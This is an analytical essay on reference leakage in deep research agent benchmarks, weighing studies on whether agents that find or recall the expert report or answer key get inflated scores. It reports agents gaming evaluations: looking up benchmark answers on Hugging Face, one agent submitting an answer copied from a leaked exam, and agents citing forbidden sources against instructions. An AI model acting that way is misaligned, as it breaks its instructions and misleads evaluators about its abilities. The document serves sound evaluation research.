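# Reference leakage: when a research agent can find or remember the report it is scored against

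## How a report is scored against an expert's report, and how that report leaks

A deep research agent is a language model that searches and reads web pages over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. A user asks it an open question, such as what the outlook is for an industry or what the state of a medical field is, and gets back the kind of report an analyst would write. *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks for comparing these agents, says they reduce hours of desk research to minutes. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer deep research agents, and several groups train open ones. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its searches, opened pages and reasoning on one task.

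Research reports are hard to grade because they have no single right answer. A program can check the answer to "in what year did the mill close?", but two experts writing about why mills close would choose different evidence and might reach different conclusions. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark with expert-written grading criteria, notes that long responses "admit many valid solutions". A language model could write the criteria and grade by them, but *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that such criteria can stray from what experts care about, and that vague ones let errors through. For example, if a criterion asks for the common causes of muscle weakness in infants, a grader who doesn't know the causes will pass a fluent but invented answer.

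Many benchmark builders therefore compare the agent's report with one that an expert has written on the same question, called the reference report or anchor report. A reference-relative score is any score that comes from comparing the agent's report with the reference report itself or with criteria taken from it. Builders use these scores to rank agents, and can also use them to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training strengthens whatever the better-scoring rollouts did. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics, or grading checklists, as the reward. Both ranking and training assume that the agent has not seen the reference report. Reference leakage occurs when the reference report reaches the agent, so that the agent's score no longer measures research.

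### Four scores and their formulas

The most direct comparison puts the two reports side by side. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, gave a judge model (a second language model that does the grading) a Wikipedia article and an agent's article on the same subject, and had it name a winner on each of 39 criteria from Wikipedia's own guidelines. With *K* criteria, the score is the share on which the judge prefers the agent's report *G* to the reference report *R*:

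$$W = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{judge prefers } G \text{ to } R \text{ on criterion } k\right]$$

A score of 0.5 means parity with the expert's report. The best agent, Gemini-3-pro Deep Research, won 58.33% of the comparisons. The judge agreed with human annotators on 83.59% of a sample of 390 verdicts.

*DeepResearch Bench* uses a graded version of the same idea. Its judge rates both reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. According to *Web$hell* (2026), the resulting score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. Experts usually write the reference reports, but according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), Google's research agent generated the ones in *DeepResearch Bench* in April 2025.

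Wiki Live Challenge has a second score, fact coverage: the share of the reference report's facts that the agent's report also states. A language model first turns the Wikipedia article into a list of facts *F*. For each fact the program fetches the ten most relevant statements from the agent's report, and a fact-checking model decides whether they bear it out:

$$C = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} c(f, G)$$

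Here *c* is 1 if the agent's report states the fact and 0 if the report omits or contradicts it, so omissions and contradictions are scored the same. The highest coverage Wang and colleagues found on Wiki Live Challenge was 30.76%. The judge rated Gemini-3-pro above the Wikipedia articles in more than half of the writing comparisons, but Gemini-3-pro covered only 28.83% of the articles' facts. There is no reason to expect a leak to change the writing and coverage scores by the same amount.

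A third method is to extract a rubric from the reference report. For DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues had a language model turn each of 132 expert articles into a task and a list of yes-or-no items, 9,430 in all, or about 71 per task. The items carry their content with them. It is not enough for a report to give reasons why small cities lose workers; it must name the mismatch in the structure of jobs that the expert named. A judge model marks every item, and the score is the pass rate:

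$$P = \frac{\text{number of rubric items passed}}{\text{number of rubric items}}$$

Before testing any agent, the builders graded each source article on its own rubric and regenerated the rubric's items if the article scored below 90% on facts or analysis. This check guards against items the language model made up. It also makes the reference report a nearly perfect answer under the rubric.

The best agent in the paper, OpenAI's, passed 45.40% of the items. An undated leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, lists a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller version of the test. Other tests have used the same format on a larger scale. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions with seven or eight items each, many of them from survey papers. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) drew 44,102 items from Wikipedia for only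 144 tasks, and the best agent reached 57.04% overall coverage.

The last of the four scores depends only on the bibliography. If *B<sub>R</sub>* is the set of works that the reference report cites and *B<sub>G</sub>* the set that the agent's report cites, citation recall is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|B_R \cap B_G|}{|B_R|}$$

Su, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *SurGE*, a benchmark for writing scientific surveys. They acknowledge that no expert's list is complete, but argue that a much-cited, peer-reviewed survey is the best available proxy for what a field regards as its core literature.

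*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to commercial agents. OpenAI's agent reached a recall of 0.033 and Google's 0.036. These low figures partly reflect the lengths of the lists. The experts' surveys cite 153 works on average and OpenAI's reports about ten, so even if every citation were correct, OpenAI's recall would be only about 0.065. *ReportBench* therefore treats recall as a secondary signal and also reports precision, the share of the agent's citations that appear on the expert's list (0.385 for OpenAI, 0.145 for Google). Recall is higher when the expert's list is shorter, as in *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), where the 72 reference surveys contribute about 53 papers each and the best agent found 20.92% of them.

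### Where the reference reports come from

ReportBench builds its test from existing literature surveys. Li, Zeng and colleagues collected papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2020 onwards whose titles contained "survey" or "review" and whose authors had noted a formal publication. A language model removed false matches, leaving 678 surveys. A language model was then given the full text and date of a survey and wrote a question to which that survey would be the ideal answer. The final test has 100 such questions, some a single sentence long and others detailed.

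Other benchmarks use different sources. Wiki Live Challenge uses 100 of Wikipedia's Good Articles, which editors have reviewed against a fixed standard. DeepResearch Bench II uses open-access review articles and institutional reports. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 brokers and similar institutions. A few benchmarks pay experts for the work instead. In GDPval, a test of professional tasks, graders compare a model's output with an expert's deliverable without knowing which is which (*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, 2026).

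Most reference reports are public, and the most obvious reason is that using published work saves labour. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labour to produce some 2,500 criteria and the prompts that go with them, over an hour per criterion. DeepResearch Bench II took a little over 400 hours of expert labour for 9,430 items, about two and a half minutes each. The second total leaves out the weeks or months of work that had already gone into the source articles, which is the labour the benchmark saved by using them.

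Public reports have also been reviewed by people who know the subject: referees and journal editors for a survey, Wikipedia's reviewers for a Good Article. They make a test reproducible too. Li and colleagues kept only articles whose licences allow non-commercial reuse and adaptation, and their public dataset gives the title, authors and web address of the source article for every task. Another laboratory can use these details to check each rubric item against its source, but anyone can also use them to find the answers.

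### Two routes to the agent

Suppose a team of hydrologists publishes a review of sinking cities in river deltas. A benchmark builder takes 80 facts from the review and asks agents why these cities are sinking and which remedies have worked. An agent that does the research reads satellite studies, municipal surveys and engineering reports. Its report includes 24 of the 80 facts, so its fact coverage is 0.30.

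In a second run, the agent's third search returns the hydrologists' review, or a copy of it on a document-sharing site. The agent paraphrases it, and its report now contains 60 of the 80 facts. This is retrieval leakage, in which the agent finds the reference report, or a copy, while browsing. Now suppose the review never turns up in a search but was in the model's training data. The model writes down the hydrologists' figures from memory, then looks for pages to cite. Reproducing the reference report from training in this way is recall leakage. The coverage may again be 0.75, but in neither case has the agent done the research that the score is supposed to measure.

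Retrieval leakage leaves the review's address in the trajectory, where an auditor can find it, but after recall leakage the trajectory may look like research the agent did itself. The two also need different remedies. A blocklist, a list of sites, addresses or keywords that the agent's search and page-reading tools refuse, can prevent retrieval but not recall. The same is true of a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of documents that replaces the live web during training or testing, if its builder has left the review out. If the hydrologists published their review after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing, the model cannot recall it but may still find it online. Only a private reference, a reference report that nobody has ever published, prevents both kinds of leakage.

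Exposure means that the reference report or its title appears in an agent's search results or in the pages it opens, whether or not the agent uses it. Search-time contamination is a broader term in the published literature for cases where a search agent encounters test questions or answers on the web during a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes several grades of it, from pages that only describe the benchmark, to pages that contain the question, to pages that state the answer.

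### When the task names its own reference

Evaluators generally keep the reference report out of the agent's instructions. The protocol in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, for example, gives the agent only the task prompt and reserves rubrics and reference reports for scoring. The prompt can still lead the agent to the reference report. If a benchmark builder uses a survey's title as the topic, the agent's most natural first query is also a search for the reference report. The problem is even more direct with an encyclopedia article, because its title is simply the name of its subject.

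In TaxoBench, agents receive the topic of a survey and must find the papers that belong in it. They retrieved the source survey itself in 119 of 504 runs, nearly a quarter. Zhang and colleagues point out that this adds no hit to the recall score, because a survey is not on its own list of citations. But an agent that went on to read the survey's bibliography could raise its recall by copying the papers listed there.

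In a re-test that gave three newer agents a neutral description of each topic, the best recall was 25.14%, compared with 20.92% in the original round. Both the agents and the wording had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much the wording affected recall.

A question written from a survey can lead an agent to that survey even without the title, because the question fits it better than any other document on the web. Li and colleagues put a date limit into every ReportBench prompt, partly to stop agents from finding the original paper. Some agents ignored the limit and fetched the paper, and the team added an explicit instruction not to cite it.

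### Overlap without leakage

Two good reports on sinking deltas will both say that pumping groundwater makes the land subside, because their authors have read the same studies. Some agreement with the reference report is therefore a sign of sound research, and a good test should detect it.

It is harder to say how much agreement is ordinary. One indication is the 30.76% coverage in Wiki Live Challenge, where agents were told to avoid Wikipedia and every statement that cited the original article was removed. RubricAtlas provides another, from professionals. It sorts the brokers' reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and lists the analytical questions that recur within each type. The average share of these questions that a single report covers ranges from 14% to 83% by type, with a median of 54%. This figure sets no ceiling on fact coverage, because it counts questions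 rather than facts and the reports concern different firms. But it suggests that competent experts on similar assignments differ a great deal in what they cover.

The way builders write tasks also adds some agreement between an agent's report and the expert's. When the RubricAtlas team re-scored its agents on only the questions that the task's source report addressed, completeness rose by 10.5 points on average. About half of the rise came from an easier mix of questions. The rest could be explained without copying if a task modelled on a report invites the analyses that the report emphasised. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of leakage. Stronger evidence would be the report's page in the agent's trajectory, long runs of identical wording, or a peculiarity, such as a misprint, that no other source shares.

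Researchers who have looked for such evidence disagree about whether leakage invalidates the scores. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* concludes that the strong results of these agents are at least partly an artifact of answers leaked on the web, and recommends testing in an isolated sandbox. The opposing view is that finding the reference report helps an agent little. Wang and colleagues detected no benefit in the RubricAtlas runs where the source report's title turned up, and in Wiki Live Challenge even an agent that often cited the forbidden article scored modestly. Much of the disagreement is about how much a single sighting helps an agent. An agent can copy a short answer as soon as it sees one, but to pass 71 checklist items it has to read the expert's whole report and include most of the contents in its own.

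## The case that findable answers invalidate scores

A score on a research test is evidence of research only if the agent produced its answers through research. On the open web, an agent may be able to copy answers from the key, and a copied answer earns the same mark as one worked out from sources. This objection to open-web scores is well founded, because browsing agents have reached the answer keys of many tests, and some deliberately searched for them.

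All of this evidence comes from short-answer tests, in which the right answer is a name, a number or a multiple-choice letter, and a program or a judge model marks the agent's answer right or wrong. It applies to research reports only by analogy.

On a short-answer test, the damage from a leak depends on how often the agent meets the answer and how much the meeting helps:

$$\text{inflation} = p\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

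Here *p* is the share of questions on which the agent encounters the answer, *a*<sub>leak</sub> is its accuracy on those questions, and *a*<sub>clean</sub> is the accuracy it would have had on them if the answers had been unavailable. To measure *a*<sub>clean</sub> directly, an evaluator has to block the leak and rerun those questions.

### Agents that look for the key

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks and found that many agents took shortcuts. An agent would search for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models, and look up the answer instead of solving the task.

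In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmark lookup" and list it among the ways a score can overstate ability. Their other example comes from computer security exercises that ask the agent to break into a system and retrieve a secret string. Some agents found the strings in blog posts instead. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that test designers can foresee every such loophole, and they expect more capable agents to find more of them.

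These cases establish that lookups happen. Measuring how often they happen, and what they are worth, takes a different kind of study.

### Scale AI's study and the term it introduced

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about data contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) describes the same problem when an agent searches for information. It defines search-time contamination as retrieving material that contains clues to an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". An agent can therefore legitimately take a melting point from a chemistry textbook, but finding it in a copy of the exam is contamination.

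In May and June 2025, the researchers ran three agents from the search company Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three tests that model developers commonly report. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, SimpleQA asks for short facts, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and used a short script to check the web addresses. They counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the dataset's name, such as "simpleqa" or "hle".

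On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of contaminated questions was between 3.36% and 3.44% for all three agents. On SimpleQA it was about 1%, and on GPQA it ranged from 1.90% to 4.15%. The headline figure of about 3% therefore fits Humanity's Last Exam best. Across all nine combinations of agent and test, 543 of 25,719 results (2.1%) were contaminated.

The check misses copies of the questions on blogs, in papers and under other names. It can also flag unrelated pages, since "hle" would match a Hugging Face page about athletes. The rate is also specific to Perplexity's agents. In the team's tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

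The official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had downloaded them and uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that benchmark builders insert so that developers can recognise the dataset and keep it out of training data. A builder can therefore take every recommended precaution and still lose control of the answers. Han and colleagues warn that search logs can spread the answers further. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and evaluating search agents, lists access to earlier agents' solution traces among five forms of answer leakage.

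### What the "up to 20%" compares

*Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that, in a single run on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the 80 questions where it had retrieved a Hugging Face copy than on the 2,299 where it had not. For Sonar Pro the gap was a little over 10 points. The conference abstract gives only "an up to 20% difference on HLE", without the terms of the comparison, so a reader could easily misread it as meaning that blocking the leaks lowers an agent's score on the exam by 20%.

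These are different questions, so the gap mixes the effect of the leak with any difference in difficulty. To separate the two, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the contaminated questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. This is the strongest result in the study, because the questions and the agents stayed the same and only their access to Hugging Face changed. It may understate the effect, since the agents could still find copies elsewhere. The logs also support this result. In one of them, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and submitted the one from the copy.

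The other two tests gave weaker results. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. They were already so accurate that this gain was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on others, although blocking Hugging Face revealed some effect for Sonar Deep Research.

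With *p* at 3.4% and a difference of 15 points, the formula estimates that scores on Humanity's Last Exam are inflated by about half a point. That agrees with the modest drops the team saw when they blocked Hugging Face for the whole test, which were far smaller than the drops from turning search off. They argue that even small errors matter at the frontier, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not reverse that lead, even if only o3 had benefited from the leak.

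But Hugging Face may be only part of the leak. In a further experiment, the agents could retrieve only pages dated before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA again fell below the default, and Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam dropped visibly. Pages written after the release, such as copies, commentary and worked examples, may have been supplying answers. Scores may also have fallen because the date filter removed legitimate sources published since then, and the filter relied on page metadata that is often incomplete. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so the half-point drop is better read as the effect of Hugging Face alone than of the whole web.

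### Medical exams and three kinds of contamination

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* uses a separate detector for each of its three types of contamination to deal with the weakness of the address check. An agent can find a dataset's page without finding an answer, since the questions and answers may be in different files.

Benchmark metadata leakage means that a search returns a web address associated with the test or with exam material in general. The team detected it by checking addresses against a list of patterns. Question-context leakage means that a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. The team measured it as the longest run of characters shared by the page and the question, divided by the question's length. Explicit answer leakage means that a page pairs the question with its answer. A judge model identified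 these cases, with instructions to reject questions that were merely similar. On 160 questions that people had also labelled, every case of leakage it flagged was correct, and it found 83% of the true cases.

The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba whose full trajectories can be inspected, on 6,803 questions from six medical tests. Medical exam questions are highly exposed to leakage because exam-preparation sites, flashcard services and forums have been copying them for years. The table shows the number of questions on which the agent came across the answer (with or without other kinds of leakage), its accuracy with web search off and on, and a hazard ratio.

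| Test | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Hazard ratio after an answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.00% | 91.28% | 4.21 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.21 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.47% | 87.34% | 2.27 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.45% | 40.61% | 2.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.44% | 24.83% | 8.92 |
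| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.15% | 76.17% | 2.20 |

The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a test drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Across the other five tests combined, the rate was 2.4%, close to what Scale AI's much simpler check had found.

The hazard ratio comes from survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here the clock counts the agent's turns, and the event is the first correct answer instead of a death. The hazard at a given turn is the chance that a run produces a correct answer at that turn, given that it has not produced one before. In the Cox model, which the team used, the hazard is

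$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 x_1(t) + \beta_2 x_2(t) + \beta_3 x_3(t)\big)$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the hazard in a run without contamination, and each *x*(*t*) switches from 0 to 1 once its type of contamination has occurred. The hazard ratio for a type is exp(β). Suppose that 100 clean runs are still without a correct answer at the tenth turn, and 10 of them reach one at that turn. With a hazard ratio of 2, about 20 in 100 would do so among runs where the answer had leaked.

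The ratio for leaked answers was above 2 on every test, though the Medbullets result narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratio of 8.92 on Humanity's Last Exam is based on only three questions, with a confidence interval from 2.46 to 32.35. The ratio for metadata alone was below 1 on five of the six tests, meaning that agents were slower to reach a correct answer after a suspicious address had turned up, possibly because an agent that is struggling searches more widely and ends up on exam sites. Question context without an answer did not reliably help either.

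A hazard ratio compares runs on different questions, and a question with copies all over the web may differ from an obscure one in other ways. The turn-by-turn record avoids this problem by following the same question from one turn to the next, and it shows that agents generally use the answer to a short question when they see it. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases at the turn where the answer leaked and in 79% at the next turn. Part of this jump is an artifact, since the team counted a turn with no stated answer as wrong, and agents may have been ready to commit to an answer anyway. But after a turn with metadata leakage, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%, so moving on by one turn does not explain the rise.

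### Does the 4% support the conclusion?

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* concludes that the agents' strong results are partly an artifact of leaked answers, and that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. The paper gives this figure for the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam but does not show how it was calculated. It is probably the 4.05-point difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious address had turned up (20.78%).

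If that is where the figure comes from, it does not measure inflation. The agent came across a leaked answer on three of these questions and got all three right. If it had got them all wrong, its score would have been 22.82%, so leaked answers can account for at most two points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the 66 questions with only metadata leakage. The agent answered 18 of those correctly, compared with 16 of the 77 clean questions, and with so few questions, chance could easily produce that difference. The address patterns are also broad. They include every page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and every address containing the word "test" or "question", which on medical topics must catch many pages that leak nothing. The same subtraction also gives *minus* 2.9 points on MedMCQA, where leaked answers were by far the most common.

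The MedMCQA results are stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion. The agent answered about 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. If those questions were of average difficulty, it would have answered about 367 of them correctly without web search, so the leaks could have added up to 114 correct answers, or 5.4 of the 14.9 points that search added to the score. The true figure is probably lower, because searching would also have helped without the leaks. If the right comparison is the agent's 90.24% accuracy on questions with no suspicious web address, the leaks inflated the score by 1.1 points.

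Leaked answers explain much less of the gain on the hardest tests. Search raised the agent's score on MedXpertQA by 12 points, or about 298 questions, but the agent had come across the answers to only 23. Even allowing for leaks that the judge model missed, something else must have caused most of the improvement. "Partly an artifact" fairly describes an old, widely copied test like MedMCQA, but it is true of recent, difficult tests only in a weak sense.

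An agent can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Because it could already answer nearly every question without search, the leaks could add at most a few correct answers. The paper also concludes that contamination can change how models rank, but the team ran no experiment comparing rankings with and without the leaks.

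### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Han and colleagues recommend that evaluators of search agents prefer tests designed to measure searching, which exams were not. One test they name, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, but it leaks too.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reported BrowseComp results in February 2026, and Anthropic corrected them on March 6 after improving its cheating-detection software. The improved software flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent configuration, in which a coordinating agent with no tools of its own assigns work to subagents that search, read pages and run code. Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran the 11 problems with the leaks removed. The model solved 8 of them again, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

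This measurement is the cleanest of the three because it supplies every term of the formula. The percentages correspond to 1,099 and 1,096 correct answers, so the model had received credit for all 11 flagged problems and then lost credit for 3. Here *p* is 0.87%, and accuracy on the flagged problems is 100% with the leak and 73% without it, so the inflation is 0.24 points. A model that solves 87% of all problems would be expected to solve nine or ten out of a typical 11, so 8 is not far from its ordinary performance.

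The changelog links to an Anthropic post on BrowseComp and evaluation awareness for details of the flagged cases. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A few months earlier, Han and colleagues had raised as an open question whether agents know when they are being tested and whether this affects how often they retrieve contaminated sources. This matters for the argument because a model has an answer key to look for only if it recognises that the question is part of a test.

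The published counts also show a higher rate for several agents than for one. The improved software flagged 3 cases (0.24% of the problems) in the best single-agent run and 11 (0.87%) in the multi-agent run. The two counts may not be comparable, because the 3 include only cases that the older software had missed, and Anthropic does not describe the 11 that way. The true single-agent rate could therefore be higher than 0.24%.

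The two corrections also used different methods, although each lowered the score by 0.24 points. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the 3 flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems, which took the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent system, it reran the 11 flagged problems, and the model solved 8 of them. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong instead, that score would have dropped to 85.94%. Marking every flagged answer wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of those problems without the leaked answer, which the reruns contradict.

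Someone who thinks that findable answers invalidate scores can accept that contamination barely changed these results and still object. Anthropic had the full transcripts, but it found after publishing a score that its detector had missed cases. It had to make the same kind of correction to its score on Humanity's Last Exam, from 53.1% to 53.0%, even though it had blocked known sources, had a model review every transcript and had people check what the model flagged. Outsiders usually see only the score. Han and colleagues base their conclusion more on trust than on the size of the effect, and trust is the stronger basis. Nobody can tell from a score alone whether contamination inflated it by a quarter of a point, as on BrowseComp, or by several points, as it may have on MedMCQA.

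### From short answers to reports

A search can return anything in its index, whether exam answers or reference reports. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that searches selected professional sources. Valyu's searches returned none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but they returned answers to most of the PubMedQA questions (65 of 100 according to the appendix, 78% according to the main text). PubMedQA's questions come from the abstracts of published medical articles, which Valyu's index includes. The risk depended on whether the index contained the material behind the test, and indexes do contain most reference reports because the reports are public.

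Agents that search longer should also find more leaks. If each opened page independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving away the answer, an agent that opens *n* pages finds a leak with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 2% for 20 pages and 18% for 200. Agents that write reports open many pages. The measurements support this idea less firmly than one might expect. Sonar Deep Research found more Hugging Face copies than the faster models in its family on GPQA, but not on Humanity's Last Exam or SimpleQA, and Anthropic's two counts are hard to compare. Single runs on the medical tests provide better evidence. Once an agent had found the text of a question, the hazard of its going on to find the answer was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as high on four of the five tests analysed. The fifth, Humanity's Last Exam, had too few cases to tell.

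The definition of search-time contamination fits reports less well because it covers material derived from the test, such as an uploaded copy of the questions. A reference report usually came first, and the builder derived the test from it. The distinction between question context and answer doesn't apply to reports either, because the source document is the answer key. For a medical question, by contrast, the source passage may be of little use without the answer. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on only 62% of the questions where it had found context but no answer.

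The biggest difference between short-answer tests and reports is how an agent can copy. A report has no single string that an agent can lift from a page and submit. The detectors in these studies look for a dataset's name in a web address or for a question paired with its answer, and neither method would catch a reference report on a ministry's website or a paraphrase of one of its chapters. An agent also either copies a leaked exam answer or doesn't, which is why accuracy on MedMCQA could jump from 19% to 79% in one turn. An agent that finds a reference report may take one figure, the whole structure, or nothing. The value of *a*<sub>leak</sub> − *a*<sub>clean</sub> could therefore be close to zero or very large, and no short-answer test can measure it for reports.

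## The case that finding the reference report gains an agent little

To benefit from a leaked report, an agent has to open it, read much of it and use its contents in its own report, sometimes against instructions. The agent can fail at any of these steps, so finding the reference report might help it very little. Three teams have looked for signs that report-writing agents had found the reference report, and none concluded that the leak had raised scores.

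The teams' figures support that conclusion less well than their summaries suggest, and the main results of one of the three audits are evidence against it.

### Agents that cited the forbidden article

For Wiki Live Challenge, Wang and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, so that no model would have learned them in training. But the articles were online when the agents wrote their own versions in mid-December, so an agent could open them. The prompts prohibited this. When a commercial agent paused to ask for direction, the annotators sent a fixed reply that repeated the ban.

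Several agents cited the target article anyway. The team's leakage rate is the share of statements in an agent's article that cite the Wikipedia page it was supposed to match. The table shows this rate next to each agent's two main scores. LangChain is an open-source framework that turns a general model into a research agent.

| Agent | Statements citing the target page | Fact coverage | Writing comparisons won |
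|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.77% | 29.21% | 27.38% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 23.35% | 28.83% | 58.33% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 14.74% | 30.76% | 35.18% |
| Qwen-3-max | 4.67% | 22.22% | 25.15% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 1.13% | 7.08% | 20.67% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.83% | 25.12% | 31.08% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 0.09% | 20.96% | 53.62% |
| Doubao | 0.00% | 22.97% | 19.13% |
| Grok | 0.00% | 20.73% | 28.38% |

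Wang and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia does not guarantee a good article, because Perplexity leaked the most and scored modestly, while LangChain with GPT-5 scored well and hardly leaked at all. They are right about that, since Perplexity cited the Wikipedia page in a third of its statements and still lost 73% of the writing comparisons. But an agent can gain from a leak and still score badly, so comparing Perplexity with LangChain doesn't show how much Perplexity gained. That would require comparing Perplexity's scores with and without the page.

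The two examples also support this case only on writing. On fact coverage their order reverses, with Perplexity about eight points ahead. The three agents that leaked most also have the three highest coverage scores, and OpenAI's agent, in fourth place, is nearly four points behind the third. If leakage and coverage were unrelated, the same three agents would top both lists one time in 84. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.64 between leakage and coverage but only about 0.28 between leakage and writing.

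Wang and colleagues removed every statement that cited the original Wikipedia article before they computed coverage. Perplexity lost a third of its statements and still came second, possibly because facts learned from the article survived the filter. An agent can read the article, follow its footnotes and cite those sources instead. It can also find the text on a site that copies Wikipedia, which a filter for the original page would miss. The program that extracts statements assigns a sentence without a citation to the next citation in the text, so an uncited sentence taken from Wikipedia passes if the next citation is to another source. Wang and colleagues also suspect that Perplexity cites only part of what it retrieves.

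The team also measured how often an agent's statements contradicted the Wikipedia article. The same three agents had the lowest conflict rates of the eleven systems tested, between 7.62% and 7.79%, while the others ranged from 9.12% to 24.69%. The leak itself may have lowered these three rates. The paper describes the filter only in connection with coverage, so the conflict count may have included statements that cited the article. If it did, and none of those statements contradicted the article, excluding them would raise the conflict rates to about 11.7% for Perplexity, 9.9% for Gemini-3-pro and 9.1% for Gemini-2.5-pro, in line with the other systems.

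This doesn't prove that reading the article raised coverage. With nine agents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the usual threshold, and the one-in-84 figure is for a pattern chosen after seeing the results. Two of the three agents come from Google and may well search the same way, so they are hardly independent cases. An agent that searches thoroughly would also find more facts and be more likely to find the Wikipedia article, even if it took nothing from it. The table is consistent with the leak being either worthless or valuable, so it can't support the claim that finding the reference report gains an agent little.

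### Listing a survey without copying its references

TaxoBench supports this view better, though not for the reason its builders give. Zhang and colleagues asked seven agents to collect papers for each of 72 surveys, for 504 runs in total. They checked whether the survey's own title appeared among the papers each agent listed, and found 119 matches: 77 for Alibaba's Qwen, 10 for DeepSeek, 8 each for Gemini and Perplexity, 7 for Grok, 5 for Doubao and 4 for OpenAI's o3.

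These 119 matches are events, not runs, so the paper's main text is wrong to describe them as 119 of 504 runs. Some runs must contain more than one match, because Qwen had 77 matches in only 72 runs. At most 114 runs can have included a match. Excluding Qwen, the maximum is 42 of 432 runs, just under 10%.

An agent gets no recall credit for naming the survey, so every recall figure stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues removed all 119 matches to its title. This result doesn't address the main concern, which is that an agent might copy the survey's reference list. The audit opens with that possibility but then checks only for the title.

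The published figures allow a rough check for copying. Qwen's recall was 4.35%, which is about 166 of the benchmark's 3,815 papers, or as many as three average surveys contribute. If Qwen had copied the full list for four of its 72 surveys and found nothing else, its recall would have been about 5.6%. So Qwen, which had by far the most matches, almost never copied a full list. This is the best evidence in the three audits that an agent can come across the reference report and get little from it.

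The same reasoning does not clear the other agents. OpenAI's o3 had four matches and the highest recall, 20.92%. Copying four reference lists could account for up to 5.6 points of that, and the published figures don't rule that out. A match also doesn't reliably show that an agent found the survey. The prompt said the user was preparing a survey and gave the existing survey's title as the topic, so an agent could have listed the title just by repeating the prompt. Matches would also miss the case an auditor most wants to catch, in which an agent opens the survey and copies its references but leaves the survey itself off the list.

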